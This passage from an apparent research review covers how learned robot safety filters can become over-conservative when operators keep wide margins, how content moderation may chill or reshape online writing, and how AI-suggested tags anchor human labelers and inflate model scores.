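Yang and Sibai compare their method with two others that need no reference controller. One, from Lindemann, Robey and colleagues' *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (2021), relabels the states at the edge of the expert data as unsafe, although the expert was safe there. To find the edge, the program lists the nearest other states for each recorded state, then picks out the states that appear on few lists. It also leaves a buffer between these edge states and the states the filter must accept. In the laptop example, the program relabels the recordings at 13 cm as unsafe, which moves the boundary further out and adds a second margin to the one the operators kept.

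Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, treat an action as unsafe if the expert rarely takes it. They train an imitation model to estimate how likely the expert is to take each action in each state. They then draw random actions, simulate the unlikely ones for one time step and label the resulting states unsafe. Operators at 13 cm almost never move closer, so a step to 12 cm is unlikely and 12 cm is labelled unsafe. Castañeda and colleagues explicitly tie safety to the demonstrator's judgement and aim to keep the robot in situations for which it has data. A boundary near 13 cm serves that aim, but it would be a mistake to take 13 cm as the distance at which harm begins.

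| Method | What it treats as unsafe | Expected boundary if operators stop at 13 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and Sibai | States that the program visits much more than the experts | About 13 cm |
| Lindemann and colleagues | The outermost recorded states | More than 13 cm |
| Castañeda and colleagues | The results of actions the experts rarely take | Just under 13 cm |

The last column assumes that training works as intended, but in Yang and Sibai's tests it often did not. In the obstacle simulation, the edge method caused no collisions, but the robot reached its goal in only 9.8% of runs. The rare-action method labelled overlapping areas both safe and unsafe because the recordings lay so close together. In another simulation, a small drone crashed in 75% of runs with the edge method, 66% with the rare-action method and 17% with Yang and Sibai's own method. So a learned boundary can be too loose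 even when the method leans towards caution.

Human demonstrations are rare in this research. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, which presents an earlier version of the edge method, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) had people steer two aircraft past each other in a web-based simulator. A filter learned from their recordings kept the aircraft apart, and at a greater distance than a filter derived by hand. Human caution can't fully explain the extra distance, because a filter learned from a program's demonstrations also kept the aircraft further apart.

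Newer methods still assume that experts avoid only what they must. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use a learned model of the machine to generate variations on each demonstration that would have scored better. They treat these variations as evidence of what the limit forbids. This avoids collecting unsafe recordings, which helps when failures are expensive. But passing the laptop at 11 cm would also have scored better than the recorded path, so the method would count it as a violation.

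### What an ideal learner recovers

Better training would not solve the problem. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) conclude that perfect inverse constraint learning would find everything outside the safe set, meaning all the states from which failure is inevitable. Control engineers call these states the backward reachable tube. An expert who never fails never enters them, so demonstrations cannot distinguish a collision from a situation that is bound to end in one. This is not a drawback for building a filter, which needs the safe set anyway.

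The proof compares how often a learner and an expert visit each state s. The learner starts with no limit, and its training rewards varied behaviour, so it visits every state at least occasionally. The best possible classifier then gives each state this score:

c(s) = log( ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s) )

Here ρ is how often each of them visits the state. If the expert never visits a state, the denominator is zero and the score is infinite, which marks the state as forbidden. Even rare visits by the expert make the score finite. The theorem assumes that the expert visits every safe state with some probability, however small. Under this assumption, the infinite scores fall exactly on the states from which failure is inevitable.

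Guarded operators violate the assumption. They never bring the cup within 13 cm of the laptop, so a cup resting safely at 8 cm gets the same infinite score as one about to hit it. More recordings from the same operators don't help, because ρ_expert stays at zero there, so even a perfect learner would forbid everything between 5 and 13 cm.

Qadri and colleagues concede that full coverage of the safe states is difficult to guarantee in practice, but they point out that demonstrations from several tasks together cover more of them. This fills gaps that come from the choice of task, but not gaps that come from a filter running during every task, because the safe states the filter blocks appear in none of the demonstrations.

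They also tested the theory on a simulated car that drove around an obstacle between about 200 pairs of starting points and goals. The inferred region resembled the true one, and they attribute the errors to thin coverage. The region also depends on the machine, so a limit learned on a sluggish car would make an agile one avoid situations it could easily escape. A project that reuses old recordings for a new arm with better brakes could therefore make the arm too cautious, even if no operator kept a margin.

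Some methods try to allow for the demonstrator's caution. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, estimate the limit and the expert's tolerance for risk together. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) allows the expert's paths to be worse than the best one by a bounded amount. Either approach could in principle attribute part of the 13 cm to the operator's caution. But both need an assumption about how people behave, because a cautious operator with a true limit of 5 cm can produce the same recordings as a bold one with a true limit of 13 cm.

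### Imitation without an explicit limit

Plain imitation teaches a robot what to do but doesn't give it a list of forbidden states. A robot trained on the guarded recordings would learn to pass the laptop at 13 cm, but it would have no rule against going closer and no examples of what to do there. If someone bumps the arm and the cup ends up at 8 cm, the robot is outside its training data, where, as Castañeda and colleagues note, a learned controller may act unexpectedly. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) adds that small departures from the expert's path can break a safety limit if they go in the wrong direction. Developers often neglect this risk and assume that the robot imitates the expert accurately and that the expert is reliable.

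Robey and colleagues advise including movements away from danger in the demonstrations. An operator who keeps a wide margin never records any, because she never gets close enough to need to back away. A robot that learned its safety limit from her demonstrations would not work near the laptop, which its owner would soon notice, whereas one trained on them by plain imitation might work well until something pushed it off its usual path.

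*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) tries to fill this gap by training a robot to judge how safe unfamiliar states are and to get back to safe ones, without estimating the limit. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) makes the opposite assumption to inverse constraint learning. It attributes experts' inefficient paths to the control interface and lets the robot look for shorter ones. This would remove the needless detour around the laptop, but might also remove a detour the operator made for a good reason.

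### Three retrainings of one filter

Suppose the project retrains its filter after each batch of recordings and sets the boundary at the distance operators kept, and the operators then stay 3 cm outside the new boundary. The table compares this case with one where the margin halves each round, perhaps because people get used to the filter.

| Retrainings so far | Filter, constant margin | Operators, constant margin | Filter, halving margin | Operators, halving margin |
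|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 cm | 13 cm | 10 cm | 13 cm |
| 1 | 13 cm | 16 cm | 13 cm | 14.5 cm |
| 2 | 16 cm | 19 cm | 14.5 cm | 15.25 cm |
| 3 | 19 cm | 22 cm | 15.25 cm | 15.63 cm |

With a constant margin, the filter's boundary is at 10 + 3n cm after n retrainings, so three retrainings move it to 19 cm, almost four times the true safe distance of 5 cm. If the margin halves each time, the boundary moves by 3 cm, then 1.5 cm, then 0.75 cm, and approaches 16 cm. Neither calculation uses the true safe distance, so retraining does not move the boundary back towards it.

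Also, the drift can only widen the boundary. While the filter works, no executed movement crosses the boundary, so new recordings can never support a narrower one. Operators who rely on the filter and move right up to its boundary would keep it at 10 cm, which is still too tight.

The example depends on why operators keep their distance. An operator who moves away to avoid interruptions will move again when the boundary moves. One who is only nervous about the laptop may stay at 13 cm after the first retraining, which would end the drift. The experiments with drivers and robot operators found little sign of wide margins and did not test whether margins move with the filter.

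Learned filters can also become tighter for technical reasons. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) examines filters that judge actions from a compressed version of the robot's sensor data. Developers calibrate these filters to accept very few dangerous actions, so if the compression makes a safe situation and a dangerous one look alike, the filter blocks actions in both. A retrained filter's limit could therefore end up beyond 13 cm even with correct labels. Mootz and colleagues studied filters trained only once, so they did not measure whether this effect builds up with repeated retraining.

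### What would stop the drift

Tasks that force close approaches would help most directly. Kim and colleagues show that a limit can be identified exactly only if it constrains the experts, meaning that they could have done better without it. Suppose operators have to pick up a cable 6 cm from the laptop. They can no longer keep a margin, but the filter still stops them at 10 cm. Such attempts would stop the boundary from moving outwards but wouldn't correct the original error. The project would have to relax the filter for these recordings to correct it, perhaps using a dummy laptop.

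Close approaches also reveal the filter's boundary in the log. In *Inverse Safety Filtering*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the position of an obstacle of known size from the difference between the commanded and the filtered action. This works only when the filter changes the command, so an operator who stays at 13 cm reveals nothing about where that boundary is.

A shared limit is easier to learn from several tasks if those tasks send people to different places. Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. A model trained on only one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training a separate model on each task and combining the results also failed. A single model trained on all ten tasks roughly recovered the real walls. In the laptop example, demonstrations of carrying cups, wiping the table and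 plugging in cables would together give better coverage than demonstrations of carrying cups alone, unless the same filter kept operators away in all three tasks.

Known physical limits can stop the drift without any new demonstrations. If measurements show that 5 cm is enough, the project can reject any learned boundary much beyond that. A robot can also take measurements as it works. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020), the robot starts with limits inferred from the demonstrations, updates them with its measurements and plans again. Its route may cross space that could be unsafe, which is more acceptable when it is carrying an empty cup than a full one.

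### Whether anyone has observed the drift

No published study appears to have observed this drift in practice. The simulations support one part of it, since learners do mark safe but unvisited states as forbidden. It is still an assumption that operators move outwards each time the filter does. Yang and Sibai's method repeats its training many times on the same demonstrations, so a human margin cannot build up.

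Research on text has a similar gap. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (2025) finds that existing work on removing harmful text from training data filters once and trains once. Meta reportedly used its Llama 2 language model to filter data for Llama 3, but nobody has systematically studied what happens when each generation filters the data for the next. A test with robots would need at least two rounds with the same operators, because a single round can reveal a margin but not whether it changes when the filter does.

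## Do people hold back when their writing is moderated?

Drivers and robot operators showed little sign of staying further than necessary from the point where a safety tool would intervene. Researchers have looked harder for this habit among people who write online, where moderators and automated tools remove posts that break the rules. Legal scholars use the term "chilling effect" when a rule against one kind of speech also discourages acceptable speech. An individual writer who holds back in this way is practising anticipatory self-censorship.

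Some researchers asked people what they would do, and others counted what people posted. A few assigned warnings or articles at random so they could estimate cause and effect. But even a randomised experiment may measure only how people say they feel.

### Fear of a penalty and pressure to conform

The older explanation of chilling effects is deterrence. Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, gave its leading account, which Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, summarises: laws and legal procedures involve fear, risk and uncertainty, and these can deter people from things they have every right to do. In a simplified form, a person posts only if

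b > p × c

Suppose a barista wants to share a safe way of pouring very hot coffee on a forum that bans dangerous advice. She values posting at b = 2 and her account at c = 30. If she thinks there is a p = 5% chance that a moderator will misread her tip and close her account, her expected loss is pc = 1.5, so she posts. If she thinks the chance is 10%, her expected loss is 3, which is more than she gains from posting, so she stays silent.

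People are therefore likely to hold back mainly posts that are acceptable but resemble forbidden ones, and to hold back more of them where rules are vague or penalties are heavy. Those who hold back are likely to be people who have little to gain or much to lose, and people who expect moderators to misunderstand them.

Penney (2022) later argued in *Understanding Chilling Effects* that conformity explains more. When people are unsure what is allowed, they follow what they take to be the social norm. Sometimes they stay silent, but more often they say what others say. *The Conforming Effect*, a law article that draws on social psychology, adds that people under surveillance may conform without realising it.

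On the coffee forum, someone who always fills cups to the rim might read ten answers that recommend leaving a centimetre and then recommend that too, even though no moderator would have objected to advice to fill the cup. Conformity can remove unusual views that are nowhere near breaking the rules. It should mostly affect people who believe they are in the minority, because those who already agree with the norm have nothing to change.

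If moderation deters people from posting, it leaves fewer posts to train on, but if it makes them conform instead, there may be just as many posts with less variety. A developer who only counts posts would miss that change.

### What people say they would do

For his 2017 article, Penney surveyed 1,212 US internet users recruited through a crowdsourcing site. They read about hypothetical situations and predicted how they would react.

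| Situation | Less likely to speak or write about certain topics | More careful about what they say |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving a personal legal notice about something they posted | 75% | 81% |
| Government surveillance of online activity | 62% | 78% |
| A vague new law against cyberbullying | 39% | 69% |

The cyberbullying law is closest to moderation, because it targets what people write to each other, and it produced the largest gap between the two answers. Many people who didn't expect to speak less still expected to speak more carefully, which fits Penney's later view that chilling effects mostly reshape speech. But being careful can also mean checking a fact or leaving out an insult. The two questions also had different formats, and people may more readily agree with a statement about being careful than predict a change in their behaviour.

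When asked whether they would challenge a legal notice they believed was mistaken, 34% of respondents said they would, 36% said they would not, and 30% did not know. If people respond to moderators in the same way, counting appeals will underestimate the number of mistakes.

A more recent survey, *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026), asked 898 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland about their habits instead of hypothetical laws. "Dataveillance" is the continuous collection and analysis of the traces people leave online. Participants rated how often the possibility of surveillance deters them, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The average was 2.44 for searching for sensitive information, 3.04 for expressing opinions and 3.19 for sharing personal information.

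People who noticed or thought about surveillance more often also reported holding back more, but the relationship was weak. On a scale where 1 would be a perfect match, it was 0.16 for searching, 0.09 for opinions and 0.14 for personal information. People were surveyed only once, so the results can't show which came first. Cautious people may pay more attention to news about surveillance.

Daoust-Braun and colleagues also tested whether a strong need to communicate, or a feeling that others expect it, weakens the relationship, and found no sign that it does. But fewer than 8% of the participants felt a strong need or expectation to express opinions online, so the survey is weak evidence about labelers, whose job requires them to give opinions.

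### A randomised experiment on awareness of surveillance

Most of the same Swiss participants had just completed a six-week experiment, so the survey is not independent evidence. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 827 people received 19 prompts, one every three days. Each prompt was a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic. For each participant, a random draw decided whether a prompt mentioned data surveillance, with a 70% chance that it did. For example, one article reported a new abortion ban in some US states, while the surveillance version reported that women were deleting period-tracking apps because of the ban.

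Participants then rated how comfortable they would feel sharing an opinion on the topic online. They could also search for information and paste in a link, and for some topics they could choose whether to answer a personal question. Because everyone saw both kinds of article over the six weeks, Festic and colleagues could compare each participant's responses to the two kinds.

After people read an article about surveillance, their comfort with sharing an opinion fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Their odds of being comfortable searching fell by 13%, and their odds of answering a personal question fell by 23%. These are causal estimates, but the opinion result measures how people said they would feel, and nobody had to publish anything. Festic and colleagues suspect the effect is larger in daily life, because participants said they trusted the university.

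The estimated effect on sharing opinions also varied between people, from a drop of about 0.50 to a rise of 0.17, so a few people may have become more willing to speak. Psychologists call this reactance, or pushing back against a threat to one's freedom. There was little evidence of lasting change. People who happened to receive more surveillance articles over the six weeks were less comfortable searching, but not significantly less comfortable sharing opinions or personal information.

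Some of the caution may have been sensible. A woman who reads that others are deleting period-tracking apps has learned about a possible danger, so declining to answer a health question is a reasonable precaution. Her refusal would count as a chilling effect only if the information was safe to give.

The Swiss results also concern surveillance rather than moderation, so they are a weak guide to how people respond to moderators. Festic and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Stoycheff showed 540 US participants a website notice about either surveillance or content moderation. Both notices caused negative feelings, but only the surveillance notice led to chilling effects. They also cite Maaß and colleagues, who in 2024 compared more than seven million comments on ten German Facebook pages from before and after a law against online hate speech took effect. The share of deleted comments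 rose slightly, but neither the number of comments nor their tone suggested self-censorship.

### A week without comments

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Blessing or a Curse?*, studied what people wrote after sudden moderation. In December 2021 a Chinese regulator told Zhihu, a large question-and-answer site, to clean up its content. The site switched off all comments for a week, hid the existing ones and gave users no explanation. Users could still post answers, which were not the target, so a drop in answers might mean that the moderation had discouraged acceptable writing.

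Questions attract fewer new answers as they get older, so a drop after the shutdown would prove nothing by itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared questions from the week before the shutdown with similar questions from September, and calculated

effect = (change in December) − (change in September)

This difference-in-differences estimate is causal if answers to both sets of questions would have followed the same path without the shutdown. By this measure, the number of answers fell by 2.1% during the shutdown and by 4% in the three weeks after comments returned. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. When Zhang and colleagues used questions from one month earlier for comparison, they again found a decline, but the reported coefficients were −0.52 and −0.26 instead of −0.021 and −0.04.

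The remaining answers were about 10% longer, used more concrete language and received more upvotes. They were also slightly more similar to earlier answers to the same question, which is consistent with conformity. However, these averages could have changed because individual writers became more conventional or because writers with unusual views stopped answering. Either would reduce the variety of a dataset, but only the first would mean that people had changed what they wrote.

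Zhang and colleagues favour a chilling effect as the explanation, partly because regular answers declined while most kinds of harmful answer did not. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the harmful groups were small. A filter from the technology company Baidu classed only 7% of the answers as harmful, and the researchers split these into six types. The same proportional decline would have been very hard to detect in groups of that size. The filter also counted some political answers as harmful, so the result depends on what Baidu considers harmful.

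The study provides causal evidence about the effect of switching off comments, but fear is only one plausible reason for the decline. Question pages had fewer visitors without comments, which accounted for about a quarter of the drop during the shutdown and 8% afterwards. Writers also lost the replies that make answering rewarding. The decline was significant for questions about news, emotions and society, but not for professional subjects such as engineering and law. Fear of moderators could explain this difference, because social topics are more likely to attract moderation, but people who answer social questions may also care more about the conversation that follows.

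### Bots and human moderators on Reddit

Reddit offers far more data on what people do after a moderator removes one of their posts. For *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) collected 11.8 million removal messages sent to 9.3 million users from 2021 to 2025. They sorted the senders by username into bots, personal accounts (presumably human moderators) and "modteam" accounts, which represent a community's moderators as a group.

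Their measure of self-censorship is a sharp fall in posting. They compare the number of posts in equal periods before and after the removal:

x = log( N_after / (N_before + 1) )

self-censorship score = 1 / (1 + e^(1.443(x + 1.846)))

The 1 added to N_before stands for the removed post. Suppose a user posted nine times before the removal. If she posts ten times afterwards, x is 0 and her score is 0.07. If she posts only twice, x is −1.61 and her score is 0.42. Because someone who posts as much as before still scores 0.07, the average score isn't the share of users whom moderation silenced.

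On average, the score was 0.072 higher after a removal by a personal account than after one by a bot, and 0.085 higher after a removal by a modteam account. Bots also came out ahead on compliance, but this is hardly a separate finding. Zhou and colleagues calculate compliance as

(1 − self-censorship) × (1 − resistance)

where resistance reflects repeated removals. Most users had no further removals and a resistance score close to zero, so their compliance is simply one minus their self-censorship.

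Zhou and colleagues suggest that a bot's message feels like the routine application of a rule, whereas a person's message feels like a judgement, but they did not ask users how the messages felt. Bots and people also handle different cases. More than half of the bot removals concerned account issues, compared with less than a fifth of those by modteam or personal accounts. Many Reddit posts are removed because the account is too new or has too few reputation points, which its owner can solve by waiting. This difference in cases can't explain the whole gap, because the gap appeared for every type of violation and was widest for harmful or illegal content. But within each type, bots may still have handled the simpler cases.

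Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't establish causes. It also can't measure how much moderation reduces posting overall, because everyone in the comparison had a post removed. And post counts don't show whether a user has stopped insulting people or stopped sharing acceptable opinions.

### Warnings before posting

A warning before posting resembles the screens that labelers see while they work. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports a randomised experiment with such warnings on Twitter, where Yang and Fratamico worked. When a user was about to post something that looked offensive, she saw a prompt to reconsider but could still post it. A control group received no prompts.

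The experiment ran for six weeks. Twitter reported that users cancelled 9% of the replies that triggered a prompt and revised 22%. Of the revised replies, 37% became less offensive. According to Gizmodo, users sent the other 69% unchanged. For every 100 prompted replies, this gives:

| What the user did | Replies |
|---|---|
| Posted it unchanged | 69 |
| Revised it without making it less offensive | about 14 |
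| Revised it to be less offensive | about 8 |
| Cancelled it | 9 |

Users who received prompts warning them about their drafts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than a control group, which gives an estimate of the prompts' causal effect. In earlier tests reported by TheWrap, 34% of users revised or dropped a tweet when prompted, and people posted 11% fewer offensive replies after their first prompt. The prompts did not cause all of the behaviour seen in those tests, because people also rewrite and abandon drafts when nobody warns them.

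The prompts also reduced the number of offensive tweets that users wrote later. Users may have learned what was acceptable, which would mean the prompts worked as intended. They may also have given up some acceptable jokes and blunt criticism because they expected another prompt. A count of offensive tweets can't distinguish these possibilities. One would also need to count acceptable tweets on similar subjects and know how many of the cancelled replies had been flagged by mistake.

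Some people respond to filters by rewording a post while keeping its meaning. A dataset built from such posts may look cleaner than it is and may contain wording that people would not otherwise use.

In the Twitter experiment, users faced no penalty for ignoring the prompt, and they sent more than two-thirds of the prompted replies unchanged. A labeler who sees a similar warning may suspect that ignoring it will count against her. If so, labelers would probably change their answers more often than the Twitter users changed their replies.

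### The case that moderation lets more people speak

Citron and Penney (2024) argue in *Empowering Speech by Moderating It* that critics of moderation overlook the people whom abuse has already silenced. They describe a lawyer, "Joan", who closed her social media accounts after a stranger secretly filmed her in a hotel bathroom and sent the video to her colleagues. Citron interviewed more than sixty victims of similar privacy violations, and nearly all had become less willing to express themselves. They also cite a 2016 report in which 41% of women aged 15 to 29 said they censored themselves to avoid harassment, compared with 33% of men of the same age and 24% of older internet users.

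The argument is that laws and platform rules deter abusers and also signal to victims that others value their participation. Citron and Penney had already developed the point about signals in *When Law Frees Us to Speak* (2019). If they are right, removing some posts can increase the number of people who speak and the range of what they say.

The evidence that abuse drives people away is strong, at least for serious abuse. Whether moderation brings them back is less clear, because much of the evidence consists of stated intentions. Citron and Penney cite a survey of 1,296 US adults in which 87% said that a law against cyber harassment would either have no effect on their speech or make them more likely to speak. Because the figure combines these two answers, it supports the claim that such a law would silence few people, but not that it would encourage many. In Penney's 2017 article, by contrast,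 39% expected to speak less under a law against cyberbullying and 47% expected no effect, so at most 14% could have expected to speak more. Since similar hypothetical questions produced such different answers, neither result is a reliable forecast.

Women in the 2017 survey were less likely than men to say the law would reduce what they shared. The association was weak, and there was no significant difference between women and men in speaking or writing. Penney suggests the law may encourage women to share more, but he notes that the same result could mean it discourages men.

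Citron and Penney also describe experiments with the media scholar Alexis Shore. In one, people who had suffered online abuse became more willing to share intimate information after learning about measures to protect it, particularly measures taken by platforms. This is better evidence that protection matters to victims, but the experiment still tested their willingness to share, not what they later posted.

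Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Matias of 2,190 online science discussions, which found that showing newcomers the community's rules reduced harassment and increased participation. This result is consistent with both theories of chilling effects, because clear rules reduce the uncertainty that makes people stay silent or copy others. But displaying rules is gentler than deleting posts, so the study doesn't show that deletions have the same benefits.

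Moderation can silence some people while encouraging others to write. If a hundred people with blunt opinions leave a forum and a hundred victims of abuse return, the number of writers stays the same, but a model trained on the forum's posts will learn from different people. To evaluate the change, researchers need to know who left, who returned and whether the lost posts were acceptable. None of the studies of Zhihu, Reddit or Twitter measured all three.

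### From unpaid writers to paid labelers

Most people who post online are unpaid, so they can stop without losing income. A labeler who quits loses income, and one who stays usually has to choose an answer. Caution can therefore reduce the number of posts on a platform, but in a labeling project it is more likely to change which labels people choose than how many they produce. For this reason, the declines in posting on Zhihu and Reddit can't be used to estimate how many labels a guard would change.

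In the deterrence formula, b is low for a labeler because she has little stake in her verdict, and c is high because she could lose her place, so even a small chance of a flag could change her answer. But she may have less reason to conform than someone posting under her own name, because her friends and followers never see her choice. She may instead judge by what the reviewer seems to want. Paid moderators whose decisions auditors grade are in a similar position.

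Conformity is still the more worrying possibility for labeling, because a label given to fit in looks like any other label. The slightly more similar answers on Zhihu are a hint that this may happen, but the people who wrote them were free to write nothing.

Citron and Penney's argument applies only partly to labelers. Labelers seldom face public abuse for their choices, so a filter that protects forum users from each other would not free them to speak. Keeping their names from clients might free them, if they fear that an unpopular judgement will be held against them on the next project.

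Developers also collect platform posts as training data, although the people who wrote them never agreed to label anything. Moderation has already shaped these posts by the time developers collect them. A developer may be able to get some removed posts from the platform, but not the replies that people cancelled or never began. A classifier tested only on what remains can appear more accurate than it is.

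## How do machine suggestions and screen layout change labels?

A labeler may see a safety tool's output on her screen before she chooses a label. The tool might suggest a tag, highlight a phrase, show a risk score or preselect an answer, and she accepts or corrects the suggestion. Developers use such suggestions to save time, and some hope that a person's approval will make a machine's label trustworthy.

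A suggestion can also anchor the labeler's judgement. Suppose she has to decide whether it is safe to fill a cup of hot coffee to a centimetre below the rim. She may accept whichever label the screen suggests, "safe" or "unsafe", because she looks for a reason to reject it and finds nothing decisive. Anchoring is probably strongest in borderline cases like this one, and a classifier learns the boundary between safe and unsafe from those cases.

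*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why people accept suggestions, drawn from research on checking how survey answers have been coded. People save effort, use mental shortcuts, trust sources they like, and expect a system's output to follow some logic. Some of this is over-reliance rather than anchoring, in which a suggestion shifts a person's own judgement. A labeler who accepts a tag without reading the post has formed no judgement to shift. The stored label is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

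### Four experts and a machine's list of topics

In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) found signs of anchoring among specialists. Four policy experts read transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India and assigned topics from a list of 20 to each paragraph. Each expert labeled one transcript without help and another with suggestions from the language model GPT-4.

With suggestions, the experts' average speed rose from 96 to 225 words per minute. Their agreement with GPT-4 rose from 43.9% to 71.5% on Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement expected by chance. One expert's agreement rose from 29.0% to 84.4%, while another's rose only from 59.6% to 62.2%, even though that expert worked almost four times as fast with suggestions. The study can't establish how large the effect usually is, because it had only four people and used different transcripts in the two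 conditions.

In an earlier stage of the study, four experts drew up the list of topics. The two who started from scratch produced 27 topics. The two who started from GPT-4's list produced 12, and spent most of their editing on merging or removing its topics. The final list, which all four agreed on, included five topics that GPT-4 had missed entirely. One was policing and surveillance, which the experts firmly defended although it took up little of the text. People who edit a suggested list are prompted to reject its bad entries, but nothing in the list reminds them of missing topics.

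### The same tags shown in three ways

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a much larger experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations. The workers read excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main set was 200 excerpts from New York conversations about health and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. Workers could choose any of 20 tags, such as "Family & Friends" for people who influenced a decision about vaccination. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it.

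A control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw a list of GPT-4's tags under each excerpt, and a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI. A fourth group saw GPT-4's tags already highlighted among the answer options. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the test of the list without the note with tags from another model, Llama 3.1, and with 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston.

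People worked more slowly with suggestions, although the researchers had predicted they would work faster. New York excerpts took an average of 54 seconds without suggestions, 66 with highlighted tags, 78 or 79 with GPT-4's list and 91 with Llama's. In Boston, the average rose from 72 to 84 seconds. Workers who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were, which may account for the extra time. Choi and colleagues' experts may have saved time because they were working through hour-long interviews, not short excerpts.

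People in all the New York groups with suggestions felt more confident and said they understood the task better. However, the failure rate on test questions was 11.6% overall and did not differ significantly between groups, so there was no evidence that their understanding had changed. The test questions came from excerpts on which nearly everyone had agreed, so they could detect workers who weren't reading but not those who accepted doubtful tags in difficult cases.

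The suggestions had a large effect on the labels. The table shows the share of GPT-4's tags that the labelers also chose for the New York excerpts.

| Labelers who had to choose the tag | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Without suggestions, 60% of GPT-4's tags failed to get a majority, compared with 13–19% when people saw them as suggestions. If the tags that already had a majority kept it, roughly 70–80% of the rest gained one with the suggestions. Both ranges cover all three ways of showing GPT-4's tags, so telling people that the tags came from AI can have changed the result by only a few percentage points. Llama's list had a weaker effect, with 65% of its tags getting a majority.

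Agreement among labelers also rose, most of all with highlighted tags. But all five people had seen the same suggestions, so their labels were no longer independent. This weakens agreement as a sign of reliable labels, which is how researchers often treat it.

The shift could change a study's conclusions. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for vaccination in the control group's labels, appearing four times. In the labels of people who saw GPT-4's plain list, it appeared 19 times and tied for second most common. Both groups read the same excerpts, so the difference came from the labeling.

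### Grading a model partly against its own answers

Developers also use human labels as an answer key to measure how well a model performs. A common measure, the F1 score, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's tags that are in the answer key, and recall is the share of the answer key's tags that the model found.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 if the model's tags match the answer key exactly, and 0 if no tags match. The score is only as reliable as the key. Suppose a model tags 20 of 100 answers about hot coffee as unsafe. Labelers working alone also tag 20, but only eight of their tags match the model's. Compared with this group, labelers who see the model's tags first add six tags that the model suggested and drop six that it did not.

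| Answer key | Model's tags | Labelers' tags | Tags in common | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels given without suggestions | 20 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 |
| Labels given with suggestions | 20 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 |

The model's answers are identical in both rows. Its score rises because the labelers' answers changed to match the model's more often, so the second key partly reflects the model's own answers.

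In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 labeled the New York excerpts once. Its average F1 score across the 20 tags was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its list. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. The largest increase for a single tag was on "Health Education & Support", where GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. On "Discussion of post-pandemic future", GPT-4 scored 0.81 against both sets of labels.

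Choi and colleagues' smaller study shows the same pattern. GPT-4 had a precision of 44.0% and a recall of 57.7% when measured against the experts' unassisted labels, and 71.4% and 79.5% when measured against their assisted labels. These averages correspond to F1 scores of about 0.50 and 0.75.

Using one model for the suggestions and testing another might not remove the problem. Llama's labels matched GPT-4's (F1 score of 0.62) more closely than either model's labels matched those of the unassisted labelers. If GPT-4's suggestions pull labelers towards the way GPT-4 applies a tag, Llama would probably score higher against their labels too. Schroeder and colleagues did not test this combination.

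A team can unknowingly test a model against labels the model helped produce. It may collect assisted labels to save money, set some aside for testing, and later forget how it obtained them. Beck (2025) points out in *Improving Annotation Quality* that performance measures cannot detect an error that occurs in both the training and the test data.

### Which machine errors people correct

To study wrong suggestions, Beck and colleagues showed 2,784 participants tables from company reports, each with a claim about the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI". Participants marked each claim correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the claims themselves, including the errors, and used expert labels to check the answers. Each person saw ten tables, and the results come from the last seven, in which four claims were wrong and three were right.

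Half of the participants had to type in the correct number whenever they marked one of the machine's claims incorrect. The extra work made them reject fewer claims, both wrong and right, than participants who only had to click. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for age, time spent and other factors. Requiring people to write a reason for overruling a flag could similarly make them more likely to accept it, whether or not it was right.

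Beck and colleagues also made the first three claims either all correct or all wrong, and offered some people a bonus for accuracy. Neither made a clear difference. People's views of AI mattered more. About 1,230 participants had answered a survey about those views a week earlier, and those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct claims.

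Scepticism may have paid off partly because so many of the claims were wrong. If w is the share of suggestions that are wrong, a labeler's accuracy is

w × share of wrong suggestions caught + (1 − w) × share of right suggestions kept

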